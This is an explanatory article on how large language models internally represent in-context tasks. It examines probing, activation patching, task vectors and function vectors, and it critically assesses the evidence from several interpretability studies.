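# How large language models internally represent the task they are performing

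## What it means for a model to represent a task

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the text before it. Its output depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training, and on the prompt, which is the text a user supplies. If the prompt contains a few worked examples of a task, the model will often perform that task on a new case without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. The same weights can produce antonyms after one prompt and French translations after another, so the difference must lie in the model's activations, the temporary numbers it computes while processing a prompt. Researchers who study task representations try to locate that difference and find out what it does.

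Almost all studies of task representation use open-weight models, because the methods require saving and altering activations. The tasks are mostly short and artificial, often with one-word answers.

### One prompt inside a transformer

Take a prompt that begins "Q: true A: false" and ends "Q: hot A:". A capable model continues with "cold". This is a few-shot prompt, one with worked examples before the query. The query alone, "Q: hot A:", is a zero-shot prompt, and nothing in it indicates that the user wants an opposite. (A single example keeps the illustration short. Experimenters generally supply several, and with good reason, since the rule "always answer false" fits one example just as well.)

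The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. With a line break before each "A" and before the second "Q", the simplest split gives fourteen tokens. Three carry content: "true", "false" and "hot". The other eleven are format tokens, the letters, colons and line breaks that stay the same whatever the task. The last colon is the pre-answer token, because the model writes its answer directly after it.

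Each token then receives a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers in a mid-sized model. Layer after layer adds to this vector, and the running total at a position is its residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the work of one layer as two additions, here with h for the stream as it enters the layer:

h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attn is the combined output of the layer's attention heads. MLP is a multi-layer perceptron, a small network that transforms each position separately. The formulas leave out a rescaling step. Since the layers only add to the vector, its value after layer 20 is the token's starting vector plus the outputs of the heads and perceptrons in those 20 layers. After the final layer, the model converts the vector at the last colon into a score for every token in its vocabulary.

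Information moves between positions only through the attention heads. Each head computes a "query" from the current position and a "key" from every position it can draw on, as *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes. The head also copies a third vector, the "value", from each of those positions into the current residual stream, and it copies more from positions whose keys better match the query. In models that write text from left to right, a head can draw only on the current position and earlier ones. The last colon can therefore receive information from "true", "false" and "hot", but nothing computed at "true" can depend on "hot".

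The first "A:" comes before any answer, so its activations cannot reflect the relation between "true" and "false". The last colon starts with the same vector in every task, so any information about antonyms that later appears in its residual stream must have come through attention heads.

### Two questions about an activation

An activation, such as the residual stream at the prompt's last colon after layer 15, carries task identity if an observer who sees only that vector could tell that the prompt concerns antonyms and not plurals or translation. A separate test is to insert the vector into a run on "Q: big A:", where nothing states the task. If the model then answers "small" and also gives antonyms for other queries, the vector is a transferable task representation.

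An observer can read the task from a vector that does not make the model perform the task when transplanted. Barez and colleagues point out that activations contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. An observer can also succeed by detecting something that merely accompanies the task. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between what a classifier can read and what affects the model's output on a different problem, true-or-false judgements by Gemma 2 9B. They split the activations used by a truth classifier into many component directions. Removing directions that mattered to the classifier but little to the model's output changed 6% of the model's answers. Removing directions that mattered to both changed 13 to 27%, depending on how many they removed, and removing random directions changed 1%.

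The opposite case, in which steering works but decoding fails, is harder to establish. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, induced tasks in six models by adding vectors to the residual stream, then used the logit lens to check whether the correct answer was visible at intermediate layers of ordinary zero-shot runs. The logit lens applies the model's final conversion into word scores to an earlier layer. In 10 of 72 combinations of task and model, the added vectors worked although the lens rarely placed the correct answer among its ten most likely tokens at any layer. A more flexible classifier recovered the answer in five of those ten. The lens detects the answer ("cold") and not the task (antonyms), so the result applies to task identity only by analogy.

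If one vector reliably makes a model produce antonyms and another reliably makes it produce plurals, the two vectors must differ, and a powerful enough classifier could separate them, as the model's remaining layers already do. A particular method of reading the vectors, usually a simple one, can still fail to tell them apart, but that failure may reflect the method's limits more than the vectors' content.

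### Reading an activation with a probe

In practice the outside observer is a probe, a simple classifier that learns to read a property from activations. To build one for task identity, a researcher writes many prompts for each of, say, ten tasks and runs the model on all of them. From every run the researcher saves the vector at one chosen layer and position, and labels it with the name of the task. A linear probe multiplies the vector h by a matrix W, adds an offset b, and turns the ten resulting scores into probabilities:

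ŷ = softmax(Wh + b)

Training adjusts the probe's parameters, W and b, using some of the saved vectors, and does not change the language model. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on vectors that were not used in training. With ten equally common tasks, random guessing would be 10% accurate.

A probe's high accuracy means more at a format token, such as a colon, than at a word like "true", which may itself reveal the task. Accuracy at a colon still needs checking. Barez and colleagues describe a control in which a second probe is trained on randomly assigned labels. If it also scores well, the classifier is flexible enough to fit almost anything. This control doesn't test whether the original probe relies on vocabulary. Attention heads may carry traces of French words to the colon, and a probe could then identify the translation task perfectly by detecting French. Comparing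 tasks that use the same words removes most of this problem.

Probing is also limited because the researcher has to choose the property in advance, as *Probing Classifiers* (2021) points out. A probe for ten tasks learns whatever distinguishes them, which may be far less than a model needs to perform any of them.

### Moving an activation into another prompt

Activation patching means replacing an activation in one run of a model with one saved from another run, then observing the output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the general procedure.

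1. Run the model on the few-shot prompt that ends in "Q: hot A:", and save the residual stream at the last colon after a chosen layer.
2. Run the model on the zero-shot prompt "Q: big A:". At the same layer, replace the vector at the last colon with the saved one.
3. Let the remaining layers finish, and record the answer.
4. Repeat this with many queries and several layers, and compare the accuracy with that of the same zero-shot prompts left alone.

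The query has to change from "hot" to "big" because if both prompts contained "hot", the saved vector might already hold "cold", and the patch would transfer an answer instead of a task. With different queries, an output of "small" suggests that the patch transferred the task, while "cold" suggests that it transferred the answer. The model can still output "small" because the patch leaves the position of "big" untouched, and attention heads in later layers can retrieve the word from there. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, avoided transferring an answer by taking their vectors from prompts that end in a dummy query.

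Overwriting has a cost, since it deletes whatever the last colon had already gathered from its own prompt. The alternative is to add a vector v to the existing stream h:

h̃ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength. Task vectors, the kind that Hendel and colleagues introduced, overwrite the residual stream at the pre-answer token. Function vectors, which Todd, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, build by summing the average outputs of selected attention heads, are an addition. (Nadaf uses the same name for a different construction, the average few-shot activation minus the average zero-shot one.)

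The choice between overwriting an activation and adding a vector to it can determine whether an experiment works. Overwriting may fail because it destroys information that later layers need. An added vector may be too weak, or existing content in the residual stream may counteract it. Addition also requires the researcher to choose a strength. Nadaf tried strengths from 0.5 to 5 and reported the best accuracy across all strengths and layers, which favors the method.

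### Sufficiency and necessity

When a transplanted vector makes a model produce antonyms, the vector is sufficient for that behaviour only in combination with the model's weights and the rest of the prompt. Todd and colleagues describe a function vector as a trigger for a procedure that the model carries out, and no one thinks the vector itself stores a list of antonyms.

To test whether an activation is necessary, researchers run the reverse experiment. They start from the few-shot run, in which the model succeeds, and replace the activation. Ablation replaces it with zeros or with its average over many prompts. Noising replaces it with the activation from a corrupted prompt, such as one whose answers do not match their queries. If accuracy falls, the model needed the original activation in that run.

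Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to show why these tests can disagree. Suppose two attention heads each bring the task to the last colon and either one is enough, as in an OR gate. Transplanting the output of either head succeeds, but removing either one changes nothing because the other remains. If the model instead needs both heads, as in an AND gate, removing either one breaks the behaviour, and transplanting only one has no effect. Both arrangements can occur in real transformers. Researchers have found backup heads that take over, at least in part, when the usual ones are disabled, and some heads depend on the output of earlier heads.

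A failed transplant from a single position is weak evidence that the position is irrelevant, because the position may affect the behaviour only in combination with another. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that a successful transplant shows that one intervention is sufficient to change the behaviour, but not whether other pathways would work equally well.

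Inserting a vector into a model may change its output through a pathway that the model does not normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) derives a case in which patching only some directions of an activation switches on a pathway that is dormant in ordinary runs. The derivation does not apply directly to replacing a whole vector, but there is still a general concern that a model can respond to an inserted vector without relying on anything like it when the examples are in the prompt.

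### Two ways to score a transplant

A transplanting experiment produces three accuracies: zero-shot, few-shot, and restored. Restored accuracy is the accuracy on zero-shot prompts after a researcher patches in or adds a task representation. Researchers combine the three into one number in two ways.

recovery ratio = restored ÷ few-shot

share of gap closed = (restored − zero-shot) ÷ (few-shot − zero-shot)

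Suppose a model answers 10% of zero-shot prompts and 80% of few-shot prompts correctly, and a patch raises zero-shot accuracy to 45%. The recovery ratio is 45 ÷ 80, or about 56%. The share of the gap closed is 35 ÷ 70, or 50%.

The two measures can differ by much more than six points. If the model had scored 40% without help, the recovery ratio would still be 56%, even though the patch had added only five points, while the share of the gap closed would drop to 5 ÷ 40, or 12.5%. The ratio counts the model's unaided accuracy as part of the patch's effect, so in the original example even a patch that did nothing would have a recovery ratio of 12.5%.

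The share of gap closed corrects for this, but it can fall outside the range from 0 to 100% and become erratic when the denominator is small, as *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (2026) warns about the same normalisation. For example, scores of 78% zero-shot, 80% few-shot and 81% restored give 150%. The measure is informative only for tasks where the examples help a lot.

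Both measures are also coarse because they rely on accuracy, a drawback that Heimersheim and Nanda stress. A patch might raise "small" from hundredth to second among the model's candidate answers and still count as a complete failure.

### The contrast under test

Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, report that probes can identify the task at nearly every format token in a few-shot prompt after the first full example, while transplants can transfer the task from only a few tokens, chiefly the one just before the answer. On this account, the model keeps information about the task throughout the prompt, but a state that can drive its behaviour forms only when an answer is due. The account would be much weaker if the probes were mostly detecting vocabulary, or if transplants from other tokens failed only because that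 state is spread across several positions and researchers had moved one at a time.

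## Reading task identity from activations

The main evidence for the claim that a language model holds information about its task throughout a prompt is a decoding experiment by Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They trained probes on activations from three open-weight Gemma 3 models (4, 12 and 27 billion parameters) and found the same pattern of results in three Qwen3 models.

### Fourteen tasks, probed at every token

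All fourteen tasks have short answers. In five, the query is a single word or name, and the model has to give a word's opposite, French translation or length, a country's capital, or a product's maker. In the other nine, the query is a list of three or five words. The model has to pick out the first, middle or last word, find the one colour or fruit among animals, count the colours or fruits, or give the position of a colour or fruit.

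Li and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for each combination of layer and token position. For each probe they used 1,400 vectors, 100 for each of 14 tasks, and held back a quarter for testing. Random guessing would be right about 7% of the time.

In the middle and late layers, the probes were almost always right at every format token. They did worse in the early layers.

The signal appears only after one complete example. Activations at the opening "Q:" cannot reveal the task because every prompt is identical up to that point. By the "A:" that follows, the model has processed "Germany" or "blue, dolphin, swan", which would let a probe rule out most of the tasks, yet Li and colleagues report no task identity until the model has processed the answer as well. This counts a little against the idea that the probes merely recognise words in the queries, but they could still be recognising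 words in the answers, such as "Berlin" or "two".

### How much vocabulary and length could explain

Li and colleagues concede that differences in vocabulary may account for part of the result. The possible size of that part follows from their list of tasks. Suppose a probe detected only what kinds of words fill the queries and the answers. French answers would give away translation, and a list containing a fruit, followed by "third", would give away the task of locating fruits. Eleven of the fourteen tasks have a distinctive combination of this sort. The exceptions are choosing the first, middle or last of five words, which all draw on the same general vocabulary, so the probe would have to guess among those three. Its overall accuracy would be

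(11 + 3 × 1/3) ÷ 14 = 12/14, or about 86%.

Near-perfect accuracy on the fourteen tasks is weaker evidence than it looks next to the 7% baseline, because a probe with no information about how answers relate to queries can achieve most of that accuracy.

Klein (2026) showed in *Decodability Is Not Validity* that probes take such shortcuts when their training data allow it. In one experiment, Klein trained probes to distinguish biographies of surgeons from biographies of nurses, using data in which 90% of the surgeons were men and 90% of the nurses were women. On Qwen2.5-7B, 65 probes were statistically as accurate as the best one. Klein then changed only the gender of the person described. The occupation score moved by 9% of the usual distance between a surgeon and a nurse in some of these probes, and by as much as 42% in others. A probe's accuracy did not reliably predict how much its score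 would move. When Klein trained the probes on data without the correlation between gender and occupation, the systematic shift mostly disappeared.

For task identity, the corresponding remedy is to use tasks that share a vocabulary, and Li and colleagues did this too. They trained probes on nine operations over lists of ordinary words, where guessing would be right 11% of the time, and report that accuracy remained high. The words no longer reveal the task, but the lengths of the lists still do, at least in part:

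| Words in the query | Words in the answer | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | choose the first; choose the middle; choose the last |
| 3 | 2 | choose the first and last |
| 5 | 3 | choose the first, middle and last |
| 3 | 3 | reverse the list; move the first word to the end |
| 5 | 5 | reverse the list; move the first word to the end |

A probe that detected only these lengths would narrow each prompt down to one row and guess within it, which would make it right for five tasks in nine, or 56%. Accuracy well above that would require information about which word goes where, which defines these tasks. Li and colleagues do not compare their probes with a baseline of this kind, so the shared-vocabulary test removes the objection about words but doesn't show how much of the remaining accuracy comes from counting them.

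The missing comparison would be easy to run. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) includes one for a different property, whether a prompt is unsafe. Alongside its probes, it reports classifiers that used only the text, through word counts, pairs of adjacent words, short strings of characters, or the number of characters in the prompt. On few-shot prompts, a word-count classifier would show how well vocabulary alone identifies the task, and a character-count classifier would show roughly the same for length, but neither could distinguish the task of choosing the first word from the task of choosing the last.

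### Eight tasks in Llama-3.2-3B

Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, used an even simpler probe on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model with 28 layers. Their eight tasks include putting a word in capitals, giving its first letter, repeating it, counting its letters and doubling a number. Each prompt contained five examples. For every task t they averaged the activations at one layer and position to obtain a centroid μₜ, then assigned a new activation h to the task with the nearest centroid:

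predicted task = the t for which ‖h − μₜ‖ is smallest

Such a probe learns only eight averages. They applied it at the last token of the final example, the separator that follows, and the first token of the new query. The results below are percentages, and guessing would score 12.5%.

| Layer | Last example token | Separator | First query token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.0 | 62.5 | 12.5 |
| 2 | 87.5 | 75.0 | 25.0 |
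| 4 | 100 | 100 | 62.5 |
| 12 | 100 | 100 | 83.3 |
| 20 | 100 | 100 | 75.0 |
| 24 | 100 | 100 | 70.8 |

The separator is the most informative of the three positions because its own token doesn't reveal the task. The last example token is part of an answer, and an answer in capitals, a single digit or the word "positive" reveals a lot about the task. That would explain why the probe already reached 75% at layer 0, where the model has done almost no processing. However, a single layer of attention is enough to bring traces of the preceding answer into the separator's activations.

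The results for the query token are harder to interpret. If the probed token is part of the query, the probe should be able to tell doubling, which takes numbers, from the tasks that take words, even at layer 0. But accuracy there is exactly chance, which suggests that the token may be the same in every task, perhaps a space. In that case, the rise to 83.3% at layer 12 would reflect information that attention heads brought from the examples.

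The percentages are also probably less precise than they look. Every one is a multiple of 1/24, as they would be if the test set had only 24 prompts, three for each task. If so, the fall from 83.3% at layer 12 to 75% at layer 20 is a difference of only two prompts.

### Tasks that share their inputs

Han, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, designed tasks that are easy to confuse with one another. In one family, each query is a newspaper sentence containing all six parts of speech, and the answer is the first noun, verb, adjective, adverb, preposition or pronoun, depending on the task. In the other, each query is a pair of five-digit binary numbers, and the answer combines them digit by digit using the logical operator AND, OR, XOR, NAND, NOR or XNOR. Each family also has a Null class with random answers, so there is no task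 to identify.

Their measure, task decodability, compares activations directly instead of training a classifier. They collected 100 vectors per task at the pre-answer token of few-shot prompts. For each vector they looked up the task labels of its ten nearest neighbours and took the most common label as the prediction. Task decodability is the fraction of correct predictions:

TD = (1/n) Σ 1[ẑᵢ = zᵢ]

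Here zᵢ is the true task of vector i, ẑᵢ is the predicted task, and the bracket is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Han and colleagues computed the score at every layer and kept the highest. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, the highest score came from layer 15 for parts of speech and layer 13 for the logical operators.

With ten examples in the prompt, the vectors for nouns, pronouns, AND and OR formed clear clusters, while those for adjectives, prepositions, XOR and XNOR overlapped with Null. Han and colleagues suggest that models encode a task better when it was common in their training text, as AND and OR presumably were.

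The results for the logical operators may simply reflect how often each operator outputs a 1. With random inputs, AND and NOR produce a 1 in a quarter of positions, OR and NAND in three quarters, and XOR, XNOR and Null in half. XOR and XNOR, the operators whose activations resemble those for Null, are thus also the ones whose answers look random. A classifier that used only the share of 1s could sort the seven classes into three groups and would be right three times in seven, or 43% of the time (50% if Null is left out). With four examples, the model's average decodability for this family was 0.43. The match may be a coincidence, and the share of 1s cannot explain why AND formed its own cluster, since NOR has the same share. Still, a score of 0.43 is weak evidence that the activations represent the operators themselves.

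#### Decodability and performance

Tasks with higher decodability generally had higher few-shot accuracy in Llama-3.1-8B. Han and colleagues found the same positive correlation in Llama-3.1-70B and in the 2B, 9B and 27B versions of Gemma-2. Both quantities rise as the prompt gains examples, so part of the correlation may reflect the amount of evidence in the prompt.

They also tracked decodability and few-shot accuracy through the training of OLMo-7B, whose developers published intermediate versions. Both grew gradually and together between 1,000 and 500,000 training steps. A common cause is again possible, since nearly every ability of a language model improves over that period.

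Interventions provide more direct evidence that the activations at this layer and position affect performance. Han and colleagues replaced them in Llama-3.1-8B with the average from prompts where the model had inferred the task correctly, or with the average from Null prompts. For well-separated tasks, which a simple classifier can read from the activations, the first replacement raised accuracy by up to about 14% and the second lowered it by up to about 15%. The corresponding changes were smaller for tasks that overlapped with Null, at about 2% and 6%.

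#### Fine-tuning early and late layers

If early layers identify the task and later layers carry it out, fine-tuning the early layers should help most. To test this, Han and colleagues fine-tuned either the first ten or the last ten layers of Llama-3.1-8B on 10,000 samples from each family. In a separate experiment, they left the weights unchanged and named the task in the prompt. The table gives averages across tasks with four examples.

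| | Parts of speech: decodability | Parts of speech: accuracy | Operators: decodability | Operators: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.68 | 25.5% | 0.43 | 26.2% |
| First ten layers fine-tuned | 0.95 | 69.4% | 0.85 | 90.2% |
| Last ten layers fine-tuned | 0.68 | 33.9% | 0.43 | 66.3% |
| Task named in the prompt | 0.97 | 34.4% | 0.90 | 57.2% |

Fine-tuning the early layers raised decodability and accuracy, and raised accuracy much more than fine-tuning the late layers did. This fits the prediction, but it doesn't show that the task encoding caused the gain in accuracy, because changing an early layer alters the input to every layer above it.

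Fine-tuning the last ten layers could not have changed decodability, because Han and colleagues measure it at layers 13 and 15, which come before the tuned layers and are unaffected by them. Accuracy on the logical operators still rose by 40 points. Either the late layers became better at carrying out tasks that the model had already identified, or they learned to use task information that a vote among ten neighbours does not detect.

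Naming the task had the opposite effect on parts of speech, making decodability almost perfect but raising accuracy by only nine points. Han and colleagues warn that the decodability score here may reflect the wording of the instruction, and for the operators the score was already high in the first layers. These results show that either performance or decodability can improve a great deal with little or no change in the other.

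### Control tasks

The probes in these three studies are simple because a flexible probe can achieve high accuracy by memorising words. Hewitt and Liang (2019) showed this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, using ELMo, an earlier language model, and probes that label each word with one of 45 parts of speech.

For the control task, they drew a random label for every word in the vocabulary and kept it fixed. If "dog" receives the label for adverbs, then every "dog" in the training and test data has that label, whatever the sentence. The consistency matters. A probe could never predict labels drawn afresh for each occurrence in the test data, however flexible it was, whereas it can learn fixed labels by recognising the word and storing its label. Hewitt and Liang then define

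selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, a difference (selectivity) of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored about the same on parts of speech, 97.3%, but scored 92.8% on the control task. Its selectivity was only 4.5 points, so its accuracy on parts of speech is much weaker evidence about ELMo.

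Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers, so the layer where a task is easiest to decode may not be the one that represents it best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% vs. 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 vs. 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes are more accurate on the first layer because individual words are easier to recognise there.

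None of the three studies of task identity reports a control task. A suitable one would give each query word a random label and train a probe to predict that label from the activation at the colon after the answer. If the probe succeeded, it could recover particular words at a format token, and the vocabulary objection would become much more serious.

A high control score may partly reflect what the activations contain, although it is usually read as a measure of the probe's capacity. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that a probe based on prompting the model scored 74.48% on a control task of this kind, which would have made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although other tests suggested the opposite. The paper's explanation is that the activations may already contain the identity of the word, which the control task requires. This ambiguity matters little when probing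 for task identity, because the concern there is that the activations contain word identities and the probe can use them.

The control has to account for the shortcut that a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether an activation saved from a model's written reasoning will work when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the true labels among activations from the same position. The real probes score higher than this control by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A similar control for Li and colleagues' list operations would shuffle task labels only among prompts with the same query and answer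 lengths.

Another baseline keeps the real labels and randomises the model. Hewitt and Liang trained a linear probe on a version of ELMo with untrained layers on top of its trained word vectors, and the probe still labelled 96.3% of words correctly. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that a simple probe detected the sentiment of film reviews with better than chance accuracy in a language model with entirely random weights, and recommends comparisons with randomised networks throughout interpretability research. Untrained attention heads also mix the vectors of earlier tokens into later ones, so some trace of the French words in a prompt would probably reach the colons without any learning. Probing a randomised Gemma model would show how much task identity can be recovered from this mixing alone.

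### Readable information and its use

A probe that passed all these checks would show that activations differ systematically between tasks, but not that the model performs a task by identifying it. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer networks on sequences generated from a fixed set of probability tables. When the set was small, the network inferred which table had generated a sequence and retrieved the probabilities it had memorised. When the set was large, it estimated the probabilities from the sequence itself, without identifying a table. Those estimates would still vary with the table, so a probe could probably identify the right table from the activations of either network.

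Examining which features the probe relies on does not help either. In the true-or-false experiments of *Decodability is Not Causality*, removing features chosen partly by their activity changed the model's answers nearly three times as often as removing those that best matched the probe's weights.

Cheng and Zhang draw the same distinction from their results. Their probes identified the task perfectly at the last example token from layer 4 onwards, yet replacing the activation there never made the model switch tasks.

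A component can affect a model's performance on a task and carry readable information about that task without holding a representation that works in another prompt. In three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, selected small sets of attention heads whose removal impaired performance on one kind of problem, such as arithmetic or clock-time calculations. Probes identified the kind of problem from these heads' outputs with 76 to 93% accuracy, although some of the main directions in those outputs tracked surface features of the prompt.

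Quirke then moved the output of one such head in Qwen2.5-7B from a prompt that asked for times to be added into one that asked for subtraction. This raised the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer by 1.209, but using an output from another subtraction prompt raised it by 1.338. The head therefore transferred general context from the prompt, not the instruction to add.

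## Moving one token's activation into a prompt without examples

Quirke moved the output of one attention head. Hendel and colleagues moved more with their task vectors, transplanting the entire residual stream at one position. Li and colleagues later repeated this experiment with one format token after another, and they base their claim that transferable task representations are sparse mainly on comparing the results across tokens.

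### The original task vectors

Hendel and colleagues proposed that a model first condenses its examples into a description of the rule and then applies that description to the query. If S stands for the examples and x for the query, the proposal is that

T([S, x]) = f(x; θ), where θ depends only on S.

T is the model's ordinary answer to the full prompt, θ is the task vector, and f is the part of the model that applies it. Nothing in a transformer enforces this division between forming θ and applying it. Attention heads at the last token can attend to the query while the early layers are forming θ, and to the examples while the later layers are applying it.

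To keep the real query from influencing the vector, the experiment computes the vector from a prompt with a dummy query. Keeping the real query and blocking attention to it worked poorly. The prompts had the form "a → b", so the later layers then run on a prompt that contains only the real query and an arrow, with no examples to attend to.

The test covered 18 tasks and seven models: LLaMA with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters, Pythia with 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion, and GPT-J with 6 billion. The tasks involved letters and short lists, translation, grammar or factual knowledge, and every answer was a single token. Hendel and colleagues chose the layer using a separate set of queries, and the best layer was at an intermediate depth in every model. On average, the vectors kept about 80 to 90% of few-shot accuracy, while zero-shot accuracy was 10 to 20%.

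On LLaMA 13B, the averages over the 18 tasks are 15% zero-shot, 79% restored and 87% few-shot. The recovery ratio is therefore 91% and the share of the gap closed is 90%. These averages hide large differences between tasks and models:

| Model and task | Zero-shot | Restored | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 13B, present to past tense | 1% | 100% | 98% |
| LLaMA 13B, French to English | 25% | 54% | 72% |
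| LLaMA 13B, previous letter of the alphabet | 5% | 34% | 50% |
| LLaMA 30B, first item of a list | 96% | 98% | 100% |
| Pythia 12B, next letter of the alphabet | 15% | 96% | 76% |
| Pythia 2.8B, English to Spanish | 10% | 26% | 76% |
| GPT-J 6B, capital to small letter | 0% | 46% | 100% |

The recovery ratio for giving the first item of a list is 98%, but LLaMA 30B did almost as well without examples, and the vector closed only half of the gap between its accuracy with and without them. On the next-letter task, the vector worked better than the examples, perhaps because the letters in the examples interfered with the model's answers. With the vector instead of examples, Pythia 2.8B lost most of its ability to translate into Spanish, but it translated from Spanish with 76% accuracy, against 82% with examples.

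#### A vector against the examples

In an ordinary few-shot run, the last token can still attend to the examples, so the model might get the task directly from them rather than from its task vector. Hendel and colleagues tested this by inserting the vector for one task into a prompt with examples of another. With a vector for capitalising letters and examples of giving the next letter of the alphabet, 77% of the answers were correct capitals. The model followed a vector for choosing the first item of a list over examples of choosing the last in 78% of cases, and a vector for the "-ing" form of verbs over examples of the past tense in 95%. The vector at the last token therefore has more influence on the answer than the examples do, at least from the layer where it is inserted.

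These numbers seem to contradict Cheng and Zhang, who never made the model switch tasks by replacing a single activation. The results probably differ because of the token position. Cheng and Zhang replaced the activation at the last token of the final example or the first token of the new query, whereas a task vector is inserted at the pre-answer token.

#### Words associated with a task vector

Hendel and colleagues applied the logit lens to the vectors to see which words the model associates with them. For French-to-English translation in LLaMA 13B, "English" was among the ten highest-scoring tokens and "translate" among the top twenty, although neither word appeared in the prompt. The vector for capital cities gave "capital" and "cities", but also "Paris", "Madrid" and "London", so it may have encoded a tendency towards particular answers as well as a description of the task. A vector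 can evidently work without resembling any word for its task. In Pythia 12B, the top tokens for the capitals task were mostly single letters, but the vector still gave 58% accuracy, compared with 82% when the prompt included examples.

### The procedure of Li and colleagues

Li and colleagues used the same Qwen3 models (4, 8 and 14 billion parameters) and fourteen short-answer tasks as for their probes. For each task, they saved the vector at the final colon of prompts with eight examples and a dummy query. They then replaced the vector at the final colon of zero-shot prompts with the saved one. They tried different layers on up to 50 development queries and kept the layer with the highest accuracy. For the final score, they used that layer on the remaining queries and counted only exact matches as correct.

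Choosing the layer on one set of queries and computing the final score on another prevents an upward bias, because the accuracy of the best of a dozen layers is inflated on the queries used to select it. Fifty queries rank the layers only roughly, since an accuracy near 50% then has a standard error of about seven points.

Exact matching is stricter here than in the earlier study, whose answers were all single tokens. A French word such as "reines" may take several tokens, and a correct beginning followed by a wrong ending counts as a failure. The patch acts only at the colon, so the model has to finish the word without another intervention, although attention heads in later layers can still read from the patched position.

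The recovery ratio can overstate how much of a task a vector conveys when the task has few possible answers. Suppose the task is to give the position of a fruit in a list of three, so the answer is "first", "second" or "third". A vector that conveyed only "answer with one of these words" would produce about 33% accuracy by guessing, if the positions are equally common. If few-shot accuracy were 60%, the recovery ratio would be 55%. Moderate ratios on such tasks may therefore reflect information about which answers are possible more than information about how to choose between them.

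### From no examples to thirty-two

Li and colleagues also took the vector from prompts with different numbers of examples, from 0 to 32, and restored accuracy grew with the number of examples. The vector is therefore more than a fixed label that the model retrieves once it recognises the task, because further examples would not improve such a label.

Few-shot accuracy also grew, and the recovery ratio stayed fairly stable. If a model's few-shot accuracy were 40% with one example and 80% with eight, a constant ratio of 75% would mean restored accuracies of 30% and 60%. If the model instead used later examples mainly by attending to them individually, few-shot accuracy would grow proportionally more than restored accuracy, and the ratio would fall.

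The ratio does not seem to be stable on every kind of task. *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* (Xiong, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of examples for three tasks on Llama-3.1-8B. Few-shot accuracy generally improved with more examples until it levelled off. On capitalisation and list reversal, accuracy with a single task vector improved only slightly and stayed far below few-shot accuracy. With eight examples, the task vector reached 6% accuracy on list reversal, compared with 48% when the examples were in the prompt.

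#### Changes in the vectors themselves

Li and colleagues measured the variance and geometric length of the task vectors after different numbers of examples. In Gemma 3, both fell as examples accumulated. Variance should fall if each additional example rules out some alternative tasks, so that different prompts lead the model towards the same state.

Later layers can change the direction of a short vector more easily than that of a long one. A layer rescales the residual stream before reading it, so doubling a vector's length doesn't change what the next layer reads. But the layer adds its output to the original, unscaled stream, so the same output turns a short vector more than a long one. Whether the shorter vectors in Gemma 3 help the model in this way is an open question.

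Some Qwen3 models showed the opposite trend, but restored accuracy in Qwen3 also improved with more examples. A task vector can therefore become more effective without becoming shorter or less variable.

*Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning* (2026) reports a related pattern for function vectors in LLaMA-2-7B. It identifies the relevant attention heads separately for each number of examples from 4 to 10, then compares the resulting vectors for consecutive numbers. Their cosine similarity approaches 1 as examples are added, which means they point in increasingly similar directions, though their lengths may differ. Each function vector is also an average over prompts, so its direction can be stable even when the activations from individual prompts differ widely.

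### Tasks that transfer badly

In Gemma 3, vectors from prompts with 32 examples restored less than half of few-shot accuracy on two of the fourteen tasks, counting the colours and counting the fruits in a list of three words. The first version of the paper reported three such tasks. In Qwen3, the vectors restored no more than half of few-shot accuracy in any of the three model sizes on the two counting tasks, English-to-French translation and choosing the first of five words.

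Li and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that a task such as counting requires the model to track intermediate results over several tokens and layers. For the query "snake, gold, indigo", the answer is "two" because two of the words are colours. With examples in the prompt, the model can already encode at "gold" that a colour has occurred and that colours are what it has to count. In the patched run, the model processes all three words before it has any information about the task. The vector enters only at the final colon, too late to change what the model computed at those words.

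The other explanation is that overwriting the activation at the colon deletes information the model still needs there. Li and colleagues suggest that adding a vector instead might work better on these tasks.

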